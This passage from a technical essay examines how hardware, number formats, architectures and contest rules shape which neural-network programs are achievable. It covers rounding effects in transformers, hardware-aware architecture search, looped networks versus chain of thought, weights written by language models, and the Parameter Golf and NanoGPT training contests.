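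The order of additions also matters, because each addition rounds its result. GPUs, the chips that run most large networks, add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware. The four-layer theorem holds for every fixed order, but weights that represent a function under one order may not represent it under another. Two chips may therefore be able to compute the same functions but need different programs to do so.

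For transformers, the order of additions even carries information. Without position labels, an exact transformer has no access to the order of its tokens, and rearranging the input only rearranges the output in the same way. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, prove that a floating-point transformer can recover the order from rounding errors. Suppose the format keeps three binary digits after the point, as one common 8-bit format does. It can store multiples of 1/8 between 1 and 2, but only multiples of 1/4 between 2 and 4. Adding the same three numbers from left to right in two different orders gives

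(1.125 + 1.25) + 1.25 ≈ 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75

(1.25 + 1.25) + 1.125 = 2.5 + 1.125 ≈ 3.5

The exact total is 3.625, and the rounded total depends on whether 1.125 came last. By making such comparisons for every set of three tokens, the network can determine the whole order except which of the first two tokens came first, because x + y and y + x always round to the same number. This works only if the tokens are all different.

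Long texts cause the opposite problem. In the same 8-bit format, a running total of 1.125 + 1.125 + … reaches 32 after 23 terms and stays there, because the next number the format can store is 36, so 33.125 rounds back to 32. A network that counts tokens by adding stops counting correctly at this point. With p binary digits after the point, floating-point transformers can represent every function that doesn't depend on token order for texts of up to 6 × 2^p − 2 tokens. For texts of 9 × 2^p tokens or more, they can't represent some of these functions. The two limits are 46 and 72 tokens for the 8-bit format, and 6,142 and 9,216 for a common 16-bit format. On a chip that kept running totals in a longer format, the count would stay correct for more tokens.

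In exact arithmetic, adding a suitable position label to each token strictly extends what a transformer can do, but with rounding, adding any nonzero label makes some different inputs identical. In the 8-bit format, for example, 0 + 16 and 0.5 + 16 both give 16. Engineers can avoid this by supplying the label as a separate number instead of adding it.

Earlier papers disagree about what recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward, can compute. Some report that these networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, and others that they are no stronger than a machine with a fixed number of states. According to *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026), both are right under their own assumptions about arithmetic. One of the paper's examples is a simple recurrent architecture that cannot count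 modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, so it cannot track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. With unsigned integers, the same architecture can count modulo any even number.

Some of the networks in these proofs are enormous. In the first version of the transformer construction, the width grows as a power of the number of values the format can store, and a 32-bit format can store about four billion. A narrower version exists but needs many more layers.

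### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Rounding rules are part of a chip's specification, but a search can also exploit physical effects that chip designers normally try to exclude. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, let a search do this in the mid-1990s (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). He used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. The experiment used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits.

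The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made this easy. Each cell passed on its signal within a few nanoseconds, a delay about a hundred thousand times shorter than the tones' periods. A genetic algorithm loaded 50 configurations in turn onto the real chip, tested each for five seconds and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones. The best of the first 50 gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best configuration made no visible errors.

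Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 mattered, and several of these had no connected path to the output. Those cells could not have affected the output of a purely digital circuit, but freezing them made the performance worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The configuration was therefore a good program for the physical chip, but not for the digital machine that the chip's designers had in mind.

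The circuit was also less portable than an ordinary digital design. The best configuration lost about 7 per cent of its score when moved to another region of the same chip. Another member of the same population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during evolution but made errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, says the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. That is plausible, but Thompson's paper reports moving the circuit only between regions of a single chip.

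Thompson proposed testing every configuration on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. In the 1995 framework, this means averaging V over several machines as well as over environments. On any one of those chips, the program that is best on average can do no better than the program that is best for that chip. How much performance to give up for portability depends on how many chips the program has to run on.

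### Networks designed around measured delays

Every network takes time to run, but the ordinary training loss doesn't include that time. Designers long estimated speed by counting arithmetic operations. *MnasNet* (2018) was an early search that instead ran candidate image classifiers on real phones and rewarded both accuracy and speed.

In the same year, Cai, Zhu and Han (2018), in *ProxylessNAS*, put the delay into the loss itself:

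loss = prediction error + λ₁ (sum of squared weights) + λ₂ (expected latency)

The search starts from a large network with several candidate operations at each point and learns which ones to keep. It calculates the network's expected latency (the time it takes to produce an answer) by multiplying each candidate's probability by its predicted running time on the target device and summing the results over all points. Because the predictions come from a formula fitted to measurements rather than from the device itself, gradient descent can trade accuracy against latency. When the search ignored latency, the resulting network took 158 milliseconds on a phone. Shrinking it to 83 milliseconds cut its accuracy to 71.8 per cent, while a similar search that included latency found a network with 74.2 per cent accuracy at 79 milliseconds.

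Cai and colleagues then ran separate searches for a GPU, a server CPU and a Google Pixel phone, and timed the three resulting networks on all three devices. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Network tuned for | Accuracy | Time on GPU | Time on CPU | Time on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 75.1% | 5.1 ms | 204.9 ms | 124 ms |
| CPU | 75.3% | 7.4 ms | 138.7 ms | 116 ms |
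| Phone | 74.6% | 7.2 ms | 164.1 ms | 78 ms |

Each of the three networks is the fastest on the device it was tuned for. The GPU network, for example, takes 59 per cent longer on the phone than the phone network does. With a deadline of 6 milliseconds on the GPU, 150 on the CPU or 80 on the phone, only the network tuned for that device finishes in time, so each network is optimal on one device. Without a deadline, the CPU network would be the best choice on all three, by a small margin. The GPU search tended to produce shallow, wide networks, which suit a chip that does many operations at once, and the CPU search tended to produce deep, narrow ones.

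The difference can be large even between two phones. *FBNet* (2018) reports that a network tuned for the iPhone X takes 19.84 milliseconds on that phone, while one tuned for the Samsung Galaxy S8 takes 27.53 milliseconds on it, 39 per cent longer. On the Samsung, the network tuned for the Samsung is faster, but by much less, at 22.12 milliseconds against 23.33.

*MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to language models, describing a search at Meta for models that start replying quickly on a phone. The researchers built a speed predictor from about 800 latency measurements on a Samsung Galaxy S25, then used it to choose which candidates to train. Of two candidate networks, the one with fewer parameters was faster only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Counting operations was only slightly more reliable for predicting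 which network was faster.

At a fixed number of parameters, the deeper networks predicted text better but ran more slowly. When the latency limit was tight enough, shallow, wide networks were the better choice. Earlier models for phones were often deep and thin because this shape gets more quality out of each parameter, so a parameter budget and a time limit can favour opposite shapes for the same phone. On the server CPU in 2018, deep, narrow networks did better. The tasks and chips were different, but it is not safe to assume that a rule such as "use deep networks on CPUs" will hold from one project to another.

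A single phone can contain several machines. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) reports measurements on a Xiaomi 15, which has a CPU, a GPU and an NPU, a processor specialised for neural networks. Reading from a small region of memory takes 1 to 2 nanoseconds on the CPU and the NPU, and more than 140 on the GPU. When the region is 64 megabytes, a read takes the NPU 251 nanoseconds. The best network for this phone may depend on which processor runs it.

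These measurements take time, but a designer may be able to calculate part of the answer instead. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) combines a formula for how well an architecture will predict text with an estimate of how fast a given chip can run that architecture. This reduces the time it takes to choose an architecture from months to a few days.

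### What moves between chips and what does not

The case against treating the chip as the machine is that most networks can be trained on one kind of chip and then run with the same weights on many others, giving nearly the same answers. Cai and colleagues assume this when they report one accuracy figure but three running times for each network. If the chip hardly affects the answers, it seems more natural to treat the network architecture as the machine and the chip as a detail.

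Even speed rankings often carry over between devices. *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports correlations above 0.95 between the latency rankings of networks on different mobile devices, so a designer could search on one phone and use the result on others. The agreement is weaker between different kinds of device. In *Latency-Aware Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the faster of two networks was the same on a CPU and a GPU only 69 per cent of the time. The order of the few best networks can also reverse between devices despite a high correlation across thousands of networks, as happened with the two FBNet phones.

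Under the standard of asymptotic bounded optimality, most of these differences would not matter. The largest slowdown in the table from Cai and colleagues is a factor of about 1.6, which a slightly newer chip would make up for. Someone who has to meet a time limit on an existing phone cannot use that standard, but someone choosing a design for the next ten years might reasonably prefer it.

The reply is that the cost of running a network does not move with the network. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) compare what one small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, costs to run on two chips. They begin with the energy of the arithmetic alone. For each token, the number of multiplications is

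N = P + 2 × layers × heads × head size × context length

where P is the number of weights used. With 1.72 billion weights, 28 layers, 16 heads of size 128 and a context of about 16,000 tokens, N is 3.6 billion. At 246 femtojoules for each multiplication and the addition that follows it, this comes to 0.89 millijoules. An NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre GPU, used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user, and 347 when sixteen users shared it. Most of the excess comes from moving data to and from memory and from the layers of software that let the chip run any model.

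The second chip, designed by their company, Exstill, would use 3.0 millijoules per token for the same model. It has not been manufactured, and the figures come from simulations of its circuits. The design builds one network architecture into the silicon, so only the weights are loaded. The architecture is therefore clearly part of the machine, and the program space is the set of weights that fit it.

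Manohararajah and Thangarasa also let their search change the architecture together with the chip, within the same limits of 125 watts and 575 square millimetres. The resulting model predicts text as well as Qwen3-1.7B but needs only 0.52 millijoules per token, less than the original model needs for its arithmetic alone. The chip could also hold twelve conversations at once instead of one. Qwen3-1.7B was therefore far from the best network for that amount of silicon and power, though nobody could have known this from its answers. In this kind of search, the chip and the architecture both change, and only the limits on the machine's power and area stay fixed.

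Rounding also depends on the chip a network runs on, and a faster chip does not make up for a difference in rounding. The effect is slight for most networks, because their training never favored weights that exploit it. Foerster's digit classifier is an exception. On a chip that kept the numbers below min, the same weights would probably compute something close to a linear function again, and most of the gain in accuracy would be lost.

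## Controlled experiments on architectures, generated steps and written weights

An engineer can compare two chips by running the same network on both. But a researcher comparing a network that answers at once with one that writes out its steps must first find good weights for each, and any difference in accuracy could come from that search instead of from the machines. Researchers try to control for this by keeping the task and most of the training the same while changing one part of the machine.

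### Training with and without written steps

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on four tasks. One task, adding up a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, suits a parallel machine. The other three appear to need one step after another: tracking five objects through a list of permutations, working out the output of a circuit, and repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime. Modulo 11, for example, repeated squaring turns 3 into 9, then 4, then 5. Li and colleagues concede that their squaring task does not quite meet the conditions under which theorists believe repeated squaring has no shortcut.

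In the simplest condition, the network learned from questions and answers alone. In the chain-of-thought condition, it also learned to write down every intermediate result. Each intermediate result is an extra label to learn from, which could raise accuracy even if the machine stayed the same. Li and colleagues therefore added a condition with hints, in which the network had to predict the same intermediate results in a single pass and could not read them back. Hints change only how training searches for weights, while a chain of thought also changes the machine that runs them.

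On the permutations, networks without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing one of five objects. Networks with a chain solved the task well. Hints always gave higher accuracy than answers alone, but the chain did better still on all three serial tasks, especially in networks with few layers. On the sums modulo 7, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths, and the chain did better mainly on long lists. A chain counted as correct only if the network predicted every token in it, so the scoring did not favour the chain.

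Li and colleagues' explanation is that when a model writes a result down and reads it back, its next pass can start from a finished value. Wei and colleagues had earlier prompted a model to write a row of dots before its answer, as long as the calculation would have been, and it did no better than when it answered directly. The explanation would also account for this finding, because the dots lengthen the output but store no results.

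The 20 per cent is what one would expect from the complexity theorems, but it is weaker evidence than a theorem. The lists had limited lengths, and some deeper network could have handled them in one pass. Training may also have failed to find weights that would have worked, as it did at first when Bai and colleagues taught small transformers to multiply. This is less likely because training still failed with the hints, which gave much of the same help as a chain.

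### Moving the steps into a loop

A looped network can also work through a sequence of steps, but it keeps the intermediate results in its internal numbers instead of writing them out. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare this with chain of thought by drawing a calculation as a graph with one node for each operation. A chain of thought works through the graph node by node, so the number of tokens depends on the size of the graph. A large enough looped network can do all the operations at one level together, so the number of repetitions depends on the graph's depth. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions in three rounds, which means seven tokens or three repetitions. Chain of thought has the advantage that a model can draw its tokens at random, so it can estimate the number of solutions to a problem by sampling,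 even in some cases where a deterministic loop could not feasibly count them.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a network that runs its block L times for every token it writes. A calculation of 12 steps takes 12 tokens with L = 1 but only four with L = 3, because each token records every third state. The block still runs 12 times, so the serial work is the same, as is the total stored information. A short chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the calculation was short. The construction assumes that the input is already arranged in the network's memory, and Zhou and Lu did not train any networks. They conjecture that training would have trouble finding such weights when L is large, because next-token prediction provides no target for the unrecorded states.

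In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped networks on a serial task. The network reads the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then has to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. If the links include 3 to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9, then the node four hops from 3 is 9. The number of hops ranges from one to 15, but no question needs more than eight steps, because a network can also go round the ring backwards.

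One experiment compared networks that run through the same number of layers but reuse them to different degrees. A block of four layers repeated eight times has 3.2 million parameters, while an ordinary network with 32 separate layers has 25.7 million. Each design had five training runs of 100,000 steps from different random starts. A run counted as solving the task if its accuracy was at least 80 per cent at every number of hops.

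| Layers in the block | Repetitions | Total depth | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0 of 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 32 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | at least 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 of 5 |

No network with a total depth of eight or less solved the task, so depth was necessary. But the ordinary 32-layer network failed every time, although it was as deep as the looped network, which succeeded in all five runs. The ordinary network's layers could hold eight copies of the looped network's four-layer block and compute nearly the same function (the looped networks also received a label for each repetition). Its best weights should therefore be about as good as the looped network's or better. Training nevertheless found working weights only in the looped network's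 smaller program space.

Much of the trouble came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The runs in the table used a rate of 0.001. At 0.0003, the ordinary 32-layer network solved the task in four runs out of five, and the four-layer looped network again solved it in all five. At 0.0001, each solved it only once. Adding training targets at three of the intermediate layers also helped, and the ordinary network then solved the task in two runs out of five at the original rate. A reader who saw only the table could easily have blamed the architecture for failures that came from the training procedure.

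The looped network also did better on a harder version of the task, a ring of 32 nodes where going backwards no longer saves any steps, but not reliably. The ordinary network never got past the first hop in three runs at a rate of 0.0003. The looped network reached six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third. The same random seed led to different weights on two types of GPU, and the number of hops that some looped networks could follow differed between the two.

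Sesodia and colleagues then used simple classifiers to look for the intermediate nodes in the trained networks' internal numbers, and found that the two architectures had learned different programs for the same task. In most runs of the looped networks, the nodes appeared in order, at about one hop per repetition. With only four repetitions, the network did several hops in each. In the ordinary network that solved the task at the lower rate, almost nothing appeared in the first 25 layers, and then all the nodes appeared within a few layers of each other.

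These networks had no training targets for the hidden hops, which counts against Zhou and Lu's conjecture. But the training questions covered every distance from one hop to 15, so each intermediate node was also the answer to an easier question. Ordinary text has no such graded series of questions, and Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that the hops would appear in order without one.

Training can also produce a slower program than the machine allows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped networks to give the running result after every permutation in a list. By combining permutations in pairs, a looped network could in principle finish 32 of them in about five rounds, and ordinary transformers did learn a parallel method of this kind. The looped networks instead went along the list at a steady speed, just fast enough to finish in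 the repetitions that training allowed: one permutation per repetition if there were as many repetitions as permutations, two if there were half as many, and four if there were a quarter as many. If running time counts against a program, a program like this is not bounded-optimal, even though all its answers are correct.

Extra repetitions after training helped these networks up to a point. On lists of 32 permutations of four objects, one group of networks got 69 per cent of the running results right with eight repetitions, about the number training had allowed for that length. Accuracy rose to 97 per cent with 16 repetitions and then fell to 78 per cent with 48.

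The networks' failures did not follow the complexity classes. The 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce are as hard for circuits as the full set of 120, but looped networks learned the 60 and at first failed on the 120. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network to combine two permutations before giving it lists, it learned the 120 as well. It was 99 per cent accurate on lists of 32 with 32 repetitions, so the machine had already been able to run the program when it first failed.

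Results for larger language models are mixed. *SanSi* (2026) describes a looped model trained on "liar chains", in which each person says another is lying or telling the truth. It solved chains of three people after one repetition, six after two and 11 after four, although the longest chains in training had eight. On chains of nine to 16, it was right 72.6 per cent of the time with eight repetitions. A single-pass model three times its size was right 51.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, even after longer training.

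In contrast, *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports that two released looped models, Ouro and Huginn, gained little after the first few repetitions on short programs that pass a value from line to line. On four-line programs, a version of Ouro stayed within ten points of chance through ten repetitions. Whether the extra steps a loop allows are useful depends on the model's weights.

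*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that in a coding model that runs its block twice, looping and a chain of thought together improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains, so loops do not simply replace written steps either. However, the version with a chain of thought had also been trained further, so its program had changed along with its machine.

### Language models that write the weights

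Gradient descent chose the weights in all of the previous experiments. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Jens Lehmann had language models write the weights directly. The tasks came from 20 families of small, unpublished puzzle games, so the models could not know them from their training data. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and chooses an action. Each family has six to 12 levels, and Lehmann held back about half of them, always including the last.

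The language model receives the game's source code, without the held-back levels or any code that solves them, and returns a player. The player then plays the held-back levels without further help from the language model. It succeeds on a level if it finishes in at most three times as many actions as an exact planner's solution, plus ten. The four main writers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Each model could revise its player up to three times after receiving the player's results on the levels the model had been shown.

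| What the model writes | Limits on the player | Held-out success, four writers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for a fixed network | 57,289 parameters, one block repeated 128 times, about 1.3 billion multiplications per action | 33–56% | 42% |
| A network of its own design | 150,000 parameters, 1.5 billion multiplications per action, loops of at most 256 repetitions, no branching on data | 68–90% | 79% |
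| A program in NumPy, a Python library for arrays | the same loop rules and caps, but more operations, such as division and comparison | 87–98% | 91% |
| An ordinary Python program | 10 seconds per action, free to simulate the game and search | 97–100% | 99% |

Lehmann required the writers to construct the weights by reasoning, without training or fitting anything, searching over weights or simulating the game while building the network. Every main writer still did far better than two simple baselines: replaying the solution to the most similar level shown, which succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, and repeating the best fixed pattern of actions, which succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time.

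The machine differs in each row of the table, but in some rows several things change at once. Lehmann added two controls to find out why networks of the writers' own design did better than the fixed one. When the writers had to keep the fixed network's wiring but described it in the new design language, the average was 43 per cent, so the language made almost no difference. When they could choose any wiring but only the fixed network's operations, the average rose to 73 per cent. Allowing the additional operations as well raised it to 79 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came with the freedom to choose the wiring. Networks that happened to stay within the fixed network's size and amount of arithmetic did about as well, so more parameters were not necessary. This part of the study was exploratory, because Lehmann specified the design language only after the results for the fixed network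 were known.

The gap between 79 per cent for networks and 91 per cent for NumPy programs is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by expressing a program as weights. It is rough because the NumPy programs had more operations and a language the writers knew well, while the instructions for designing a network included a complete example. The ordinary Python programs did well partly because they ran on a less restricted machine. In a single attempt without simulation or search, Python players averaged only 40 per cent.

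Lehmann also trained the fixed network in the usual ways on the levels shown to the writers. The best method was to train it to imitate a program that computes the shortest solution. The network then solved 95 per cent of the starting positions it had trained on, but only 11 per cent of the held-out tests. With reinforcement learning, it solved 8 per cent. Lehmann points out that this comparison between writing and learning is unfair, because the writers could read the rules in the source code, whereas the learners saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per family and variations on them.

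A further test showed that both results were well below the machine's limit. When training included the held-back levels, the same network solved 90 per cent of them. Some setting of the 57,289 parameters is therefore at least that good on those levels, although the test did not measure generalisation. Whether that setting is a better program depends on the environments in E. When Lehmann permuted the colours, the network trained on every level fell from 90 per cent to 26, while Astra's written networks scored almost as well as before. If E includes games in unfamiliar colours, weights that score 56 per cent on the original test can be the better program.

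The written weights look very different from trained ones. In the networks that the writers designed, 93 per cent of the parameters are exactly zero, and most of the others are small whole numbers or powers of two. Many of them carry out logic. To compute "not x", for example, a network can use

1 − min(ReLU(x), 1)

which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. Lehmann calls these networks programs in network form. Gradient descent did badly with designs of this kind. Astra's designs solved 89 per cent of the held-out tests with the weights Astra wrote, but 1 per cent when Lehmann trained them from random weights. In nine of the 20 designs, at least 99 per cent of the weights had no gradient at the start, so training had almost nothing to follow.

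Written weights were also sensitive to rounding. Lehmann scored the final networks in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In TF32, a faster format that rounds numbers more coarsely, 11 of 60 written networks for the fixed architecture changed some of their decisions, so the number format is part of the machine for these networks. The decisions changed because written weights often rely on large numbers that cancel exactly.

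Small random changes to the weights did more damage. Changes of about one ten-millionth of a typical weight reduced the success rate of 18 written networks from 51 to 31 per cent, and changes of one ten-thousandth reduced it to 5 per cent. The first stage of reinforcement learning reduced it to 4 per cent, about the same as a random change of equal size. When Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, Astra and Sol produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise. Reinforcement learning still ruined them, because its first update to these weights was 10 to 100 times larger.

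### Which weight settings belong to the program space

Lehmann's fixed network had 57,289 parameters whether a language model wrote their values or gradient descent adjusted them, but the two methods produced very different programs. This raises the question of whether L_M contains every setting of the weights or only those that training can reach.

The 1995 definition favours including every setting of the weights, because a network runs written weights just as it runs trained ones, and the learning algorithm is not part of the agent. If only reachable weights counted, L_M would change with the learning rate. For the same ordinary 32-layer network on the ring task, it would contain no working program at a rate of 0.001 and several at 0.0003. It would also depend on the order of the lessons and on which GPU the researchers used. Worse, the results of a poor training method would count as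 optimal, because any better weights that the method could not reach would be excluded.

The case for counting only reachable weights is that nobody can use the others. An engineer choosing between two architectures gets only the weights that training finds, so a better setting of the 25.7 million parameters is not much help if training can't reach it. Language models can now write some weights that training misses, as in Lehmann's games, but those games have exact rules and short solutions, and few other tasks do. If modern cryptography is sound, no efficient training method will find the weights for a pseudorandom function. Reachability can also be made precise. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds suitable weights for one serial task when the model uses a chain of thought.

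Including every setting seems the better choice for the definition, provided that anyone who reports an experiment also states how they searched. Write T for a training method and T(M) for the weights it returns on machine M, which vary from run to run. Then

average of V(T(M), M, E) ≤ max of V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M

An experiment measures the score of the weights that training found, while bounded optimality concerns the score of the best weights the network could have. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on the best one. Training on every level reached 90 per cent, so the best weights for Lehmann's fixed network score at least 90 per cent on those levels. Failed runs, however many, don't give an upper bound, because a different learning rate or curriculum may succeed. Only a theorem or an exhaustive search can rule out better weights.

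Comparing two machines in this way shows what a change of machine does under one training method, which may be all that matters to someone who intends to use the same method. The result may not hold for another method, as the learning rates on the ring task showed, or for a network of another size. The largest network that Sesodia and colleagues trained has about 26 million parameters, and current language models have billions. Researchers can afford to train a small network five times at each of three learning rates, which can expose a bad search. Few companies could afford to do this with their largest models, so it is harder to tell whether a poor result at that scale comes from the machine or the search.

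## Contests and scaling studies that fix different budgets

Public contests can search more widely than a single research group, because hundreds of people look for good networks under the same rules. The rules fix one resource, such as bytes or minutes, and leave others free. If contests with different rules reward different designs, the rules are a likely reason, although the entrants and starting networks differ too. In three current contests, entrants train language models on text from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, but each contest fixes something different.

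### Sixteen megabytes

OpenAI ran the contest Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. OpenAI's terms allowed 16 MB for the weights and training code together, and ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. Evaluation had a separate limit of ten minutes on the same chips, according to the contest's questions and answers on Mintlify, a documentation site. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text:

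BPB = − Σ log₂ p(token | tokens before it) / number of bytes

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8. OpenAI's starting network scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score before the deadline was 1.058, which is 13.6 per cent lower than the starting network's. OpenAI also accepted a slightly later entry that scored 1.057.

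Parameter Golf comes close to the parameter-space reading, but it limits bytes instead of the number of parameters. Entrants could therefore store each weight in fewer bits and use the saved space for more weights. At 8 bits per weight, 16 MB holds at most 16 million weights before compression. At 6 bits, it holds about 21 million. Paudel and Sheshappanavar estimate that moving from 8 to 6 bits freed about 4 MB, which entrants used for wider layers and to increase the number of layers from nine to 11. Submissions that used even coarser formats, in which weights had only two or three possible values, scored worse on average than submissions that did not.

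Rounding a finished network to 6 bits damages its predictions. Many entrants therefore also rounded the weights in every forward pass during training, so that they computed the loss on the network they would submit. They ignored the rounding step in backpropagation. This is a compromise between the two methods in Foerster's experiment, because the loss comes from the rounded network and the gradient from an ideal network without rounding. GPTQ instead rounds the weights after training and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the errors.

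Repeating layers adds depth without adding bytes, as in the theorems on looped networks. The blog post *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* describes the final design, which had 11 layers and ran layers 3 to 5 three times, for 17 steps in all. The extra steps slow training, so the loop switched on only after 35 per cent of the training time.

It is hard to tell from the contest how much each technique contributed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compare the average scores of submissions with and without a technique. By this measure, GPTQ improves the score by 0.155 and repeated layers by 0.079. But entrants who adopted a late technique had usually copied the earlier improvements too. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, both effects fall slightly below zero. The techniques may still help, since the strong submissions without them may have had other advantages. A controlled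 experiment would have to retrain the same network with and without each technique.

### Where the model ends and the evaluation begins

Entrants made one of the largest early gains without changing the network or its weights. The original evaluation cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the network had to predict the start of each block with almost no context. Entrants switched to overlapping windows that moved forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token about 960 tokens of context. This took 16 times as many forward passes, within the ten minutes allowed for evaluation, and lowered the score by 0.032.

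Test-time training changes the weights during the evaluation. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* singles out a version in which the network scores a chunk of text, trains on that chunk, and then scores the next chunk with its new weights. This training changes only small added tables of weights, which the network resets at the end of each document. Later entries also trained the main weights on documents they had already scored, and kept those changes. The final design used about 480 of the 600 seconds of evaluation for test-time training.

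This made it unclear what the 16 MB limit covered, because the adapted weights produced the predictions but were not in the submitted file. OpenAI accepted the method after careful review. The contest had started without a complete set of rules, and discussion among the participants led to four requirements:

- The probability of a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
- The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1.
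- The network must score a chunk before it trains on it.
- Each token receives exactly one score.

Two of these requirements, predicting from earlier tokens alone and scoring before training, match the condition in the 1995 definitions that an action cannot depend on the future. Under those definitions, the changing weights are part of the internal state, much like a chain of thought, and the program is the starting weights and the code that updates them. Gradient descent is normally outside the agent, but here it is part of the program, and the time it takes counts towards the evaluation limit. The contest also counted ordinary training code towards the 16 MB, although this code is not used after training if the network does not adapt.

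The need for a single score per token is less obvious. Choosing the best of several scores for a token requires knowing the token. Suppose one predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another always gives tails 0.9. Choosing the better of the two after every toss of a fair coin gives a score of 0.15 bits per toss, though no valid predictor can average less than 1 bit. Sarimsaljook (2026), a contributor, defended a method that scored each token several times under different adapted weights and kept the best score, arguing that each score came from a valid prediction, just as with overlapping windows. But with overlapping windows, the choice depends only on how much context a token has, so it does not use the answer.

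Entries that broke the rule that probabilities must add up to 1 reported scores between 0.8 and 1.0. They blended the network with PPM-D, an old compression method that predicts each byte from the few bytes before it. To split a token's probability p among its n bytes, they gave each byte p^(1/n). If four two-byte tokens with different first bytes each have a probability of 0.25, their first bytes get 0.5 each, which adds up to 2. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* reports that the blend brought no gain with correctly calculated probabilities.

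This casts doubt on one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's main findings. They found that n-gram backoff, which also predicts from counts of short sequences, had the largest remaining advantage (0.080) among strong submissions. They excluded scores below 0.9 as suspect, but OpenAI had verified only 61 of the scores they collected, and some of the invalid ones were probably above 0.9.

### Fixed loss and fixed data

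In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, entrants compete to train a language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 on unseen text in the shortest time, using eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, over which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported in June that an automated research system had reduced the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

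The speedrun doesn't limit the size of the finished network, but any change that slows training has to save at least as much time elsewhere. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes an 81.2-second record from May and the many failed ideas that preceded it. Halving the width of the feed-forward layers saved about 13 seconds, but the loss ended 0.04 too high. Starting with shorter texts made each step faster, but the software had to recompile whenever the length changed, which took more time than the shorter texts saved.

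Exclusive self-attention was the idea that worked. Attention at each position partly returns information that the position already holds, and this technique subtracts some of it. A learned number for each attention head sets how much to subtract. The technique added only 36 parameters, and the network reached the target in 30 fewer training steps, which saved about 0.6 seconds.

Q Labs runs the NanoGPT Slowrun, which fixes the data at 100 million tokens and rewards the lowest loss. Its unlimited track has few restrictions on computation. The first network had 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 3.402, and by late April 2026 the record was 3.001. Every record after the first averaged the predictions of several networks. Large networks needed unusually strong weight decay on so little data, so the apparent best size depended on the training method. A network of 1.4 billion parameters beat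 one of 2.7 billion when both were trained without suitable measures against overfitting, but the larger network was better with heavy weight decay.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a cheaper way to obtain many networks for the same task. They ran training only twice and saved a copy of the network after every two passes through the data, making 128 copies in 256 passes. Raising and lowering the learning rate between copies made them differ, and after a warm-up each copy learned partly from the predictions of the previous one. The combined prediction is

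p(token) = Σ w_i p_i(token)

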